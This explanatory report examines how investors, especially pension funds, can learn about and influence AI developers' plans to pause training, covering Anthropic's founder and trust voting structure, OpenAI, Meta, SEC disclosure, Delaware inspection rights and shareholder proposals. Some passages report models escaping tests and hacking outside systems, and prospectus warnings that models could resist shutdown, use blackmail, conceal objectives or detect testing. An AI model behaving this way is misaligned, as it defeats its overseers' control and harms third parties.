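Under Anthropic's prospectus, the trust alone elects the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the board, and the founders' 50.1% counts only in elections for the other directors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the trust elects four directors and the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect three, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* applies the founders' 50.1% to the election of directors in general, while The National Law Review writes that the trust picks the board. Each account is right about only some of the seats.

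A pension fund with Class A shares can therefore vote on only three of the seven directors, and the founders can outvote it on those three.

### How the founders' 50.1% works

The Class F share does not carry a fixed number of votes. As Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains from the final prospectus, its weight adjusts so that it always equals 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole. If all the other voting shares together carry V votes, the Class F share carries:

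F = V × 50.1 / 49.9 ≈ 1.004 × V

If the other shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues 2 billion new Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 12.05 billion, so the company can sell any amount of new stock without the founders losing control.

Suppose the pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish the conditions under which it would stop training. The founders use the Class F share to vote against, and every other shareholder votes in favour. The resolution fails with 10 billion of 20.04 billion votes, or 49.9%.

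In practice, the resolution would probably do worse, because the founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million for each founder, about 1.5% of the company, or roughly a tenth in total. If they voted those shares against the resolution too, it would get about 45% of the vote. In a company with one vote per share, the founders would have about a tenth of the votes, and the fund could beat them fairly easily.

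Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and for most decisions a majority directs the whole Class F share. Any four founders are therefore enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Four founders own about 6% of the company. Unlike at Meta, no single founder controls the result.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split the same way as the Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders vote. Say three founders support the fund's resolution, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders back it by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the resolution passes with 60%. The fund can therefore win without the support of four founders, as long as four do not agree to oppose it. This is easier than persuading four to support it, but still difficult with a group that has worked together for so long.

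The Class F share has no expiry date. A founder can leave Founder LLC by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and the others can remove one for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic buys the share back for nothing. The two periods total about a year and a half, though the Los Angeles Times, using the earlier preliminary prospectus, put the total at about three years. The Straits Times reports that successors to the founders count towards the minimum, so the share could outlast the founders.

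After that, Class A holders would decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not. But at the same time, Anthropic's board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders might wait up to three years to vote against a particular director.

### Who can overrule the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body most likely to protect a decision to stop. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The trust doesn't run the company or set its strategy. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and its powers in the prospectus are similar. But the board chooses the chief executive, so the four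 directors the trust elects could presumably dismiss him if they voted together, unless that decision needs more than a bare majority.

If the trust's directors wanted to pause training and the founders did not, the result would depend on who could change or abolish the trust, which has shifted over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped to design the trust, described a safeguard that let a large enough majority of stockholders override it. The majority required would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside reading of an earlier version of the company's charter, found that changing the trust's powers in the charter also required the consent of 75% of the board. The trust's own appointees could have withheld that consent once they held most of the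 seats. The author warned that the unpublished agreement behind the trust might offer another way round it.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, sees the investors' power to end the trust as a strength. Interviewed for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he argued that trustees who can lose their position will push the company in their preferred direction without going too far. He said this in June, before the founders' share became public.

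Mowshowitz concludes from the published prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, the trust exists to check the decisions of the same people who can overrule it. Fried's argument would then be weaker, because the trustees would be holding back to please management and staff, who may have their own reasons to keep training models.

Employees could also side with the trust. Most Class E votes are allotted in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so those who have given up the most money have the most votes. Many Anthropic employees joined the July appeal for government help with a slowdown. Founders who wanted to override a pause would need support from employees, who might prefer the pause, though how they would vote is untested.

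The rules would matter little if the trustees never wanted to stop anything. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust has real power over who sits on the board, but the fund cannot tell from the share structure what the trustees would consider too dangerous.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's directors, to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions.

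On paper, OpenAI's foundation has more control than Anthropic's trust. The foundation chooses the whole board, while the trust chooses a bare majority, and Gioino does not describe any power that would let OpenAI's investors abolish the foundation. OpenAI's shareholders cannot vote out a director for approving a dangerous training run or blocking a profitable one.

Almost every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a new training run and the foundation's committee had doubts, the committee would be asking the foundation to oppose a decision that most of its own directors had just helped to make. Fried also says that Altman selected the current board. Fried does not expect the board to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks people should judge such a structure over decades, allowing for successors who may get on less well.

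The arrangement could also change before the pension fund can buy shares. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI found it hard to list at a good price and so asked the state attorneys general who approved the restructuring to let it change the terms. If that happens, future shareholders will have influenced OpenAI's governance before they own any shares, because the company wants their money.

### Founder control at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

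None of the other three listed developers has a trust or foundation above its board. Their founders' power comes from shares with extra votes or, in some cases, from investors holding shares with no votes.

xAI's safety plans are a matter for the SpaceX board, along with rockets and satellites. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times. He can answer the pension fund's question about stopping on his own authority, and shareholders can do very little if they dislike the answer.

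Zuckerberg's control of Meta is easier to measure. At the start of October 2026 he owned 13.4% of the company and had about 60.6% of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. The other shareholders owned 86.6% and had 39.4% of the votes, so a stake of a given size carries about ten times as many votes in his hands as in theirs. A resolution he opposes can get at most 39.4% of the votes, so he has a bigger margin than Anthropic's founders, and he doesn't need three colleagues to agree with him.

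In October, Meta announced that it would give shareholders a new class of non-voting stock. This would let Meta sell shares to raise money for AI without diluting Zuckerberg's votes. He could also sell up to half of his stake over time and keep a majority of the votes, even with about 6.7% of the company. A committee of Meta's board suggested ending his extra votes if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold much of his stake. Zuckerberg indicated that he would not support that.

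Investors have gone to court over Meta's plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg. The plaintiffs include the pension fund for California's teachers and the Danish pension group PFA, and they allege that the board approved the plan under undue pressure from Zuckerberg, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta has agreed not to issue the shares while the case goes on, and CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* gives the trial date as 19 April 2027. *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* (Rutz, 2026) reports that a Delaware court has already blocked a plan to preserve the founders' control at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

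Courts can therefore restrain a founder whom other shareholders cannot outvote. But these cases concern fairness between shareholders, and a judge who stopped Zuckerberg from entrenching himself further would not rule on Meta's safety plan or take away the votes he already has. Investors in Anthropic also have less reason to complain, because Anthropic created the founders' share before its listing and described it in the prospectus, whereas Cloudflare tried to change the terms seven years after going public.

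Google, now part of Alphabet, did much to make such structures respectable. elDiarioAR's *Los “millonarios de papel” de la IA* traces the practice among big technology companies to Google's decision, about two decades ago, to create different kinds of share to protect its founders. Google announced non-voting stock in 2012, and shareholders sued. The settlement left the new shares without votes but required Google to compensate holders if the shares traded at a discount of more than 1% in their first year.

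### Investors that are also suppliers

Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic through Class N shares, which normally have no votes, so their shares give them less voting power than someone with a single Class A share. They also have influence as suppliers, because they sell Anthropic much of the computing power it needs to train and run its models.

The largest of these commitments in the prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times, is $120.5 billion to a SpaceX subsidiary. Google is due $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. These total about $390 billion. Many of the deals cannot be cancelled, and some run for ten years. If Anthropic spread the payments evenly over a decade, it would owe $39 billion a year, but it would owe more at first if the shorter contracts were large. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion.

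These bills put pressure on Anthropic without anyone making a threat. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would still owe the money and would have to earn it from other products. Before signing such a contract, a cautious company would want to know how long it could afford to pause. The fund could ask Anthropic this as a financial question, which companies are more used to answering than questions about superintelligence.

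The suppliers that own shares in Anthropic have mixed interests. A supplier that is paid in full whether or not Anthropic uses the computers might not mind if Anthropic paused, but as an investor it would want Anthropic to grow. Its shareholding therefore doesn't show whether it would support a pause.

### Do investors make developers put profit before safety?

Many people worried about AI believe that investors push developers to put profit before safety, and the main historical evidence comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. Gioino reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and investors had no power to remove them. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. After five days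 of pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and staff, Altman returned and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

The episode shows that a board's formal independence may not survive a serious conflict. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and on staff it couldn't replace, and it could lose both. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites the episode as evidence that OpenAI may already have drifted a long way from its original commitments despite its unusual structure. On this argument, a company that needs ever more capital and talent gradually fits its decisions to the people who supply them, without investors having to order anyone to cut a safety budget.

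The fight over who should lead OpenAI is weaker evidence about safety decisions in particular, because the board was not trying to halt a training run or delay a model. Investors and employees also wanted the same outcome, so nobody can tell whether investors would have succeeded alone. Some employees may have backed Altman because they too owned valuable equity, and others because they thought the board had acted badly. If the employees had supported the directors, Microsoft would have had far less to threaten the board with.

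Fried and Idan Reiter draw a different lesson from the same events. They count only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. After boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent.

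In Fried's view, OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left. He thinks guardians do better when investors can restrain them. I would not put much weight on this pattern, because it rests on only three cases, one of which is an ice cream company. But it suggests that removing investors' power entirely might leave a safety-minded board more exposed, because investors who cannot vote will look for stronger forms of pressure.

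It remains unproven that investors override particular safety decisions, since these accounts include no example of a developer dropping a safeguard because an investor objected. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Both decisions presumably cost it some revenue, and investors kept funding it. The second decision was not purely a safety measure, though, since a company short of computing power might have made it anyway.

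Anthropic's finances also make it doubtful that investors could recently have forced it to act. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so an investor's threat to withhold another billion would have had little effect. Pressure is more likely to come from its dependence on customers and its long computing contracts, and founder control does not reduce either source of pressure.

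Developers may also want to move fast without pressure from investors. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In February, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it blamed competition between developers. Investors finance that competition, so their influence is hard to separate from it, but the founders chose to take part. Better evidence of investors' influence would be board minutes recording an investor's objection shortly before the developer dropped a safety measure, or a supply contract that tied money to a model's release date. The pension fund could ask a developer whether any such contract exists.

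### The argument over founder control

Supporters of founder control want developers to be able to take costly precautions. For example, Anthropic might find signs of dangerous behaviour in a new model and delay it for a year, and its shares might fall by 40%. In an ordinary listed company, impatient shareholders could then replace the board at the next annual meeting with one that would release the model. A rival or a hostile government's allies could also try to buy the company cheaply. Anthropic's structure makes both much harder, and the company has long worried about authoritarians obtaining powerful AI.

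The founders have also reduced their personal interest in the share price by pledging 80% of their equity to charity. Each founder's holding was worth roughly $20 billion at the listing, so each would keep about $4 billion and could still lose a lot of money if the shares fell. A founder may also want the other $16 billion to be worth more so that there is more to give away.

Critics object that nobody outside the group can correct it. According to the Los Angeles Times, Class A shareholders could do "nothing" if Anthropic's management proved unequal to the challenge. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a paper on unequal voting rights, reports that companies combining two classes of stock with staggered board terms have returned less than benchmark indices, and that institutions invest less in companies with unequal votes. These findings concern financial returns and don't show whether founders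 are careless about safety, since a developer that sacrificed profit to be careful would also look bad on that measure.

Meta's shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times. Extra votes are supposed to protect founders from investors who want short-term profit, but Mark Zuckerberg's protected him from shareholders who wanted more caution. Those shareholders might still have failed if all shares had carried equal votes, but Meta would have had to persuade its investors first.

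I think critics of founder control have the better case on accountability, and its supporters have the better case on takeovers. Founder control protects the founders' decisions, good or bad, so whether it helps or harms depends on whether they are more careful than their shareholders. Today's investors would probably not be more careful than the founders on average, because most own the shares to make money and few have asked developers about stopping.

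Some remedies would add a check without giving shareholders control. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who compared OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A legal requirement would stop a company from abolishing its committee, although founders could still influence who sat on it.

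The pension fund could also ask for extra votes to expire after a set period, perhaps seven or ten years, unless ordinary shareholders agree to renew them. Founders would keep their protection during the period when they say it matters most, and would have a reason to explain their decisions to the shareholders whose consent they would later need. Zuckerberg has refused milder terms, and Anthropic's founders have not offered a time limit.

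## What investors can find out, before and after a stock market listing

A pension fund that will never outvote a developer's founders may still have a reason to own shares, because they can bring information as well as votes. How much the fund learns depends on whether the company is listed and, if it is private, on the size of the stake and who holds it.

### Investing before a listing

A private company has to tell its investors very little, so large investors often negotiate "information rights", which are contractual rights to accounts and other documents. The American venture capital industry's model contract gives "major investors", those whose stake exceeds an agreed size, annual and quarterly accounts and a budget for the coming year. They may also visit the company and question its managers. The company can withhold trade secrets, and can refuse information to investors that are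 competitors.

With these rights, a fund might learn that a developer plans to double its spending on computing next year. It would not learn what the company will do if nobody can control the resulting model, unless it had negotiated for safety documents too. Microsoft did get something similar from OpenAI. By 2023 the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. But Microsoft had committed billions of dollars and supplied the computers, and the board oversaw the release of models rather than their training.

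Some investors get a seat on the company's board. A director sees the board's papers and can ask under what conditions the company would stop training, but must keep company information confidential, so other shareholders don't hear the answer. An observer attends meetings without a vote, and the company can usually ask observers to leave when the board discusses sensitive items. Microsoft took an observer's seat at OpenAI after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the two companies' relationship.

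Developers also have to consider what else their investors own. At least 95 investors have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a PitchBook tally in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These investors could usefully compare the two companies' answers about safety, but each company has a reason to withhold anything that might help the other.

Most pension funds invest in private companies indirectly, through a manager whose fund holds the shares and has the contract with the developer. A large pension fund can demand extra reporting before it commits its money, but it has much less leverage afterwards because it usually cannot withdraw for years. Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, therefore overstates a little when he writes in Institutional Investor that investors in this position get only what the manager chooses to share. He also writes that almost nobody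 asks managers whether they looked into safety before investing.

Even finding out which AI developers a fund has invested in can be hard, as with AustralianSuper, Australia's largest pension fund. In April 2026, *Australian pension giant AustralianSuper nabs OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI stakes* (Peach, 2026) reported from the fund's filings that it held private stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. CNA's *AustralianSuper digs down on AI 'picks and shovels'*, based on an interview with the fund's head of international equities, confirms that it invested in Anthropic before the listing and lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among its holdings, but Peach's report is the only source for the OpenAI stake.

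AustralianSuper discloses more than many of its peers. It publishes its holdings twice a year, up to 90 days after the date they describe, and names many of the companies that its outside managers have bought. But some private equity managers have not given it permission to disclose what they hold on its behalf, and they are not required to. The fund's three million members could therefore wait months to learn that their savings were invested in an AI developer, or might never learn it. The list of holdings also does not include information about the developer's safety plan.

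Calvello suggests questions a pension fund could ask its managers. Who outside the company can verify that its controls work? How quickly would the fund hear if a control failed? Does anybody have defined authority to halt deployment, and has that person ever used it? A manager can ask these without any expertise in AI, and a fund can ask them before it signs, when the manager most wants its business. The fund should also ask about halting training, which Calvello's list leaves out.

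Large private investors can lose access to information when a company lists. Under the model contract, their information rights end at the public offering because public reports are expected to replace them. US rules also restrict what a listed company can tell selected shareholders privately. An early investor in Anthropic may have lost the right to see the company's budget, and perhaps regular conversations with management, and received public reports instead.

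### What US securities law requires

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the form is the prospectus. The company cannot sell shares until the registration takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains, but it can submit drafts confidentially and publish the document late in the process. Anthropic (2026) announced its first confidential draft on 1 June. The public version appeared on 26 October, and trading began 24 days later.

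The prospectus settled questions that professional analysts had been unable to resolve, including founder control and the future of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which PitchBook (2026) still treated as unknowns in June. A filing can also reveal another company's business. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment from the same month, noted that SpaceX's filing had revealed Anthropic's contract to rent computing power from xAI, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic had not yet published anything comparable.

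After listing, a company files an annual report with audited accounts and an updated list of risks, along with shorter quarterly reports. Anthropic's first annual report should be due by the end of March 2027. A listed company must also report certain events, usually within four business days. These include the departure of a chief executive and the signing of a major contract, and in 2023 the SEC added serious cybersecurity incidents. The theft of a model would probably qualify. A model that broke into somebody else's computers might not, because the rule covers damage to the company's own systems and information.

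That gap matters because the second kind of event has already happened. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Neither developer was listed at the time. If they had been, their lawyers would have had to decide whether the incidents were "material", which generally means that a reasonable investor would consider them important. A dangerous event could fail that test if it cost little money and the company was worth over a trillion dollars.

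Because of the same test, securities law does not require a company to publish a safety plan as such. A company must describe its business, its finances and the main risks to its shareholders, and it must mention a safety plan only if leaving it out would make one of those descriptions misleading. In 2024 the US Supreme Court confirmed that under the main anti-fraud rule a company is not liable for pure silence, only for statements that are false or that mislead because they leave something out. Securities law therefore usually allows a developer that has never said when it would stop training to remain silent on the question.

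Outsiders cannot yet learn about OpenAI through any of these duties. CNA expects the company to list next year (*Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) points out that it will then have to disclose its risks, perhaps including existential ones. OpenAI must publish its confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, so the pension fund may have only a few weeks to read a very long document and ask about it. The fund could prepare by writing its questions now.

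### What Anthropic told investors

In September, Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, described a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that was not yet public, in which risks took up about 80 of 261 pages. The version that Anthropic filed in October has 93 pages of risks out of 335, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The section grew, but its share of the document fell from about 31% to 28%. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, gives a word count for the section that would take nearly five hours to read at an ordinary speed.

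Many of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 are ordinary business problems, such as keeping staff, buying enough chips and a legal dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warns that models could resist being shut down, or use blackmail to keep themselves running.

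The most useful passages for a fund interested in the long-term plan are about Anthropic's ability to check its models. Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The September draft described models' awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation" on assessing their safety.

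Anthropic also warns that a model could pass its flaws on to later models in ways that are hard to detect, and that new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them. Some of a model's abilities might be discovered only after its release. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that the company might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at considerable expense.

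These warnings matter for any promise to stop, because a rule such as "we will pause if tests show the model is dangerous" becomes weaker if the tests become less reliable. Anthropic has now told investors that it expects they might. The fund could reasonably ask how unreliable the tests would have to become before the company treated that as a reason to pause.

Mowshowitz read the filed prospectus closely and thinks it understates the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem. He also reads it as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone. His view is compatible with Nolan's description of the risk disclosures as perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, because even a couple of sentences about extinction are startling in a prospectus. Page count is also a poor measure of how seriously the company takes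 the risk.

Anthropic said in the draft that new models drive its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. An investor who believes this should expect a long pause to be very expensive, and may learn more about stopping from this passage than from the warnings. The draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, and press accounts of the filed version mention none either. Accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs, but not how much of that is for safety, so investors cannot see how much Anthropic spends to avoid needing a pause.

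Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders could lose their entire investment but no more, and others would have to bear the remaining $3.5 trillion. Chakravorti's main complaint is that the prospectus counts harms only as costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else, including who checks its AI and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. A universal owner, such as a pension fund, would have a financial interest in reading it.

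The risk section of SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus took up 38 of the main body's 277 pages, or about 14%, and covered a business that launches rockets, runs satellites and trains the Grok models. Length alone does not show whether SpaceX or Anthropic was franker. But three months after SpaceX listed, Wang and Soni wrote that few companies, if any, had warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. If so, SpaceX's shareholders have probably received a much less explicit warning about AI than Anthropic's, although both groups own part of a frontier developer.

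### Whether the warnings bind anyone

Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect the company. If investors lose money and sue, the company can reply that it warned them. It therefore has a reason to list every conceivable danger and very little reason to say which ones are likely. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings quoted by CBS News, says companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Once a company is listed, the law reinforces this incentive by giving forecasts in its annual reports special protection from lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them. This protection does not cover a first public offering.

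The case for taking the warnings seriously is that securities law punishes false ones. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and most of the directors must sign the registration statement. If it contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that anyone intended to deceive them, a liability that does not apply to a blog post about safety. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them a strong reason to investigate.

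A company can also get into legal trouble by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would be taking a legal risk if it warned that a model "could" escape its controls while hiding that one had. The break-ins of July 2026 pose less of a legal risk because they were already public.

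On balance, the warnings are fairly good evidence of what Anthropic believes now, but weak evidence of what it will do. "Models could resist shutdown" commits the company to almost nothing, but the statement that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques describes the present and could be proved false. A fund reading the prospectus would benefit from asking Anthropic for the evidence behind statements in the past or present tense.

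Even a true and precise warning does not stop the company from doing what it warned about. If Anthropic says it may release models faster than it can evaluate them, and then does so, it has told investors the truth. Shareholders can also recover only money they have lost. A buyer who paid $100 in the offering and holds shares worth $70 when the lawsuit begins can claim up to $30, and one whose shares have risen can claim nothing. The remedy is useless for the worst outcomes, such as AI killing everyone, in which case Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's shares would perform the same as its bonds.

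Liability may even make developers vaguer about their commitments. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A lawyer who took this seriously would advise the company to say nothing rather than publish a numerical threshold for stopping, because a court could easily see if the company had missed it. The threat of lawsuits will not produce specific commitments, so investors who want them would have to ask for them.

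The fund may soon be able to see how closely the SEC questioned Anthropic on these points. SEC staff comment on draft prospectuses, and the agency publishes their letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, the earliest publication date falls in the second half of December 2026. If the staff asked for evidence behind a safety claim, the reply could be more informative than the prospectus.

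### What is open and what is closed

A shareholder in Anthropic can now read the prospectus alongside the safety documents that the company publishes under its own policy. Together they cover some parts of a long-term plan much more fully than others.

| Part of the plan | What a shareholder can learn | What remains closed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Anthropic's public view of when AI could automate research, and its warning that progress may outrun evaluation | Internal forecasts and most results from models still in training |
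| Research on control | Public goals, and the reasoning in published risk reports | Redacted passages, and total spending on safety |
| Conditions for stopping | The wording of the policy, and the contracts that would make a pause expensive | How the company would judge its lead over rivals, and how long it could afford to stop |
| Who decides | Who elects the directors, and how many votes the founders have | What the directors and trustees have read, and how they voted |
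| After a stop | Almost nothing | Whether the company has worked out an answer |

Anyone can read most of the safety material in the middle column without owning shares. The listing mainly made public the contracts, the accounts and the rules on control. These help investors judge whether a promise to stop would hold up under commercial pressure, but they do not include the promise itself.

Anthropic's trustees are much better informed than its shareholders. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief them regularly on safety. They can also ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer. A fund might not need all the confidential material if it knew how often the trustees had used these powers. Anthropic could publish that number without disclosing any of the material.

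### Asking for the board's papers

Delaware law gives shareholders two further sources of information. The first is a statement that public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, must send their shareholders at least once every two years. It covers how well the company has promoted its public benefit and served the people its conduct affects. It must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the results.

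This sounds close to a report on a safety plan, but the board chooses the standards and the law does not require an outside check. A developer could judge itself by the number of safety papers it publishes and report success every time. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. The fund could ask the board to adopt a more demanding standard, such as the share of safety goals met on time. If the board agreed, the law would require the company to report against that standard.

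The second source is the right to inspect company records. A stockholder in any Delaware corporation, private or listed, can demand them for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to its interest as a stockholder. A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some credible evidence that it may have occurred. Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, and an inspection now normally covers formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers directors received before a decision. It generally doesn't cover emails or internal test results.

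Shareholders have used this right effectively on safety matters. At Boeing, investors obtained board records only after two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They argued from the records that no board committee had been responsible for monitoring aircraft safety. A Delaware court let their lawsuit against the directors go ahead in 2021. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

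Anthropic's policy could make such an inspection more useful. If the company decides to go ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models already create much of the same danger, its board and the trust must both approve the decision, according to GovAI. That approval should leave minutes and board papers of the kind that stockholders can request. A fund would still need a proper purpose, and Anthropic could insist that the fund keep the papers confidential.

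The right belongs to whoever owns the shares. A pension fund that invested through a manager's fund does not own shares in the developer, so it would have to persuade the manager to make the demand. The Delaware rules do not apply to xAI's parent, SpaceX, because it has been a Texas company since 2024.

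## Shareholder proposals and votes on AI

A pension fund that owns Alphabet shares can publicly ask the company its question about stopping by submitting a shareholder proposal. Alphabet normally has to print the proposal in its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, and let them vote on it. Shareholders may soon lose this option, because the SEC has proposed repealing the rule that requires companies to include such proposals.

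### Filing, exclusion and withdrawal

Even quite small investors can file shareholder proposals under Rule 14a-8. An investor needs $2,000 of shares if they have held them for three years, $15,000 if for two years, and $25,000 if for one. HR Policy Association listed these thresholds when the SEC proposed them, and the SEC adopted them in 2020. The company sends the proposal to its shareholders with its own materials, so the filer doesn't have to pay to reach them.

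A company that wants to leave a proposal out must notify the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before it files its final proxy materials, and must rely on one of the grounds in the rule. For AI, the most important ground is probably "ordinary business", which covers everyday decisions that belong to managers. Apple failed to keep a union-backed AI proposal off its ballot in 2024 because the SEC sided with the filers, according to Fortune (2024). The pension fund could expect a similar objection from Alphabet. Asking for a report on how the board would decide to stop training would be safer than demanding a particular threshold, which the company could call micromanagement.

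Most shareholder proposals are non-binding, or "precatory". Congressional Research Service (2026) defines precatory proposals as those that recommend or request an action rather than amend the bylaws. Filers word their proposals as requests because state law generally gives the board the power to run the company.

Filers often care more about the negotiation than the vote. A company may offer a meeting or a new policy to avoid an awkward result, and the filer withdraws the proposal in return. In Canada, the investor group MÉDAC asked 14 companies to sign the government's AI code of conduct. Shareholders voted the proposal down at nine of them, but MÉDAC withdrew it at others after talks, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026). Alphabet (2026) complains in its proxy statement that some filers keep proposals on the ballot for publicity even after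 making progress in talks. When a filer does withdraw, other investors lose the public vote result, and the private understanding that replaces it may give them nothing they can check.

### The SEC steps back

SEC staff used to tell companies whether they agreed that a shareholder proposal could be excluded. On 17 November 2025 they stopped judging most cases. A company could still get a letter of no objection just by stating that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) ended those letters in August.

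Amazon's ballot shows how much SEC staff review of exclusion requests mattered. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, filers withdrew three, and the remaining four went to a vote. In 2026, without that review, Amazon tried to exclude seven and none reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Alphabet filed only one exclusion notice and Meta filed none.

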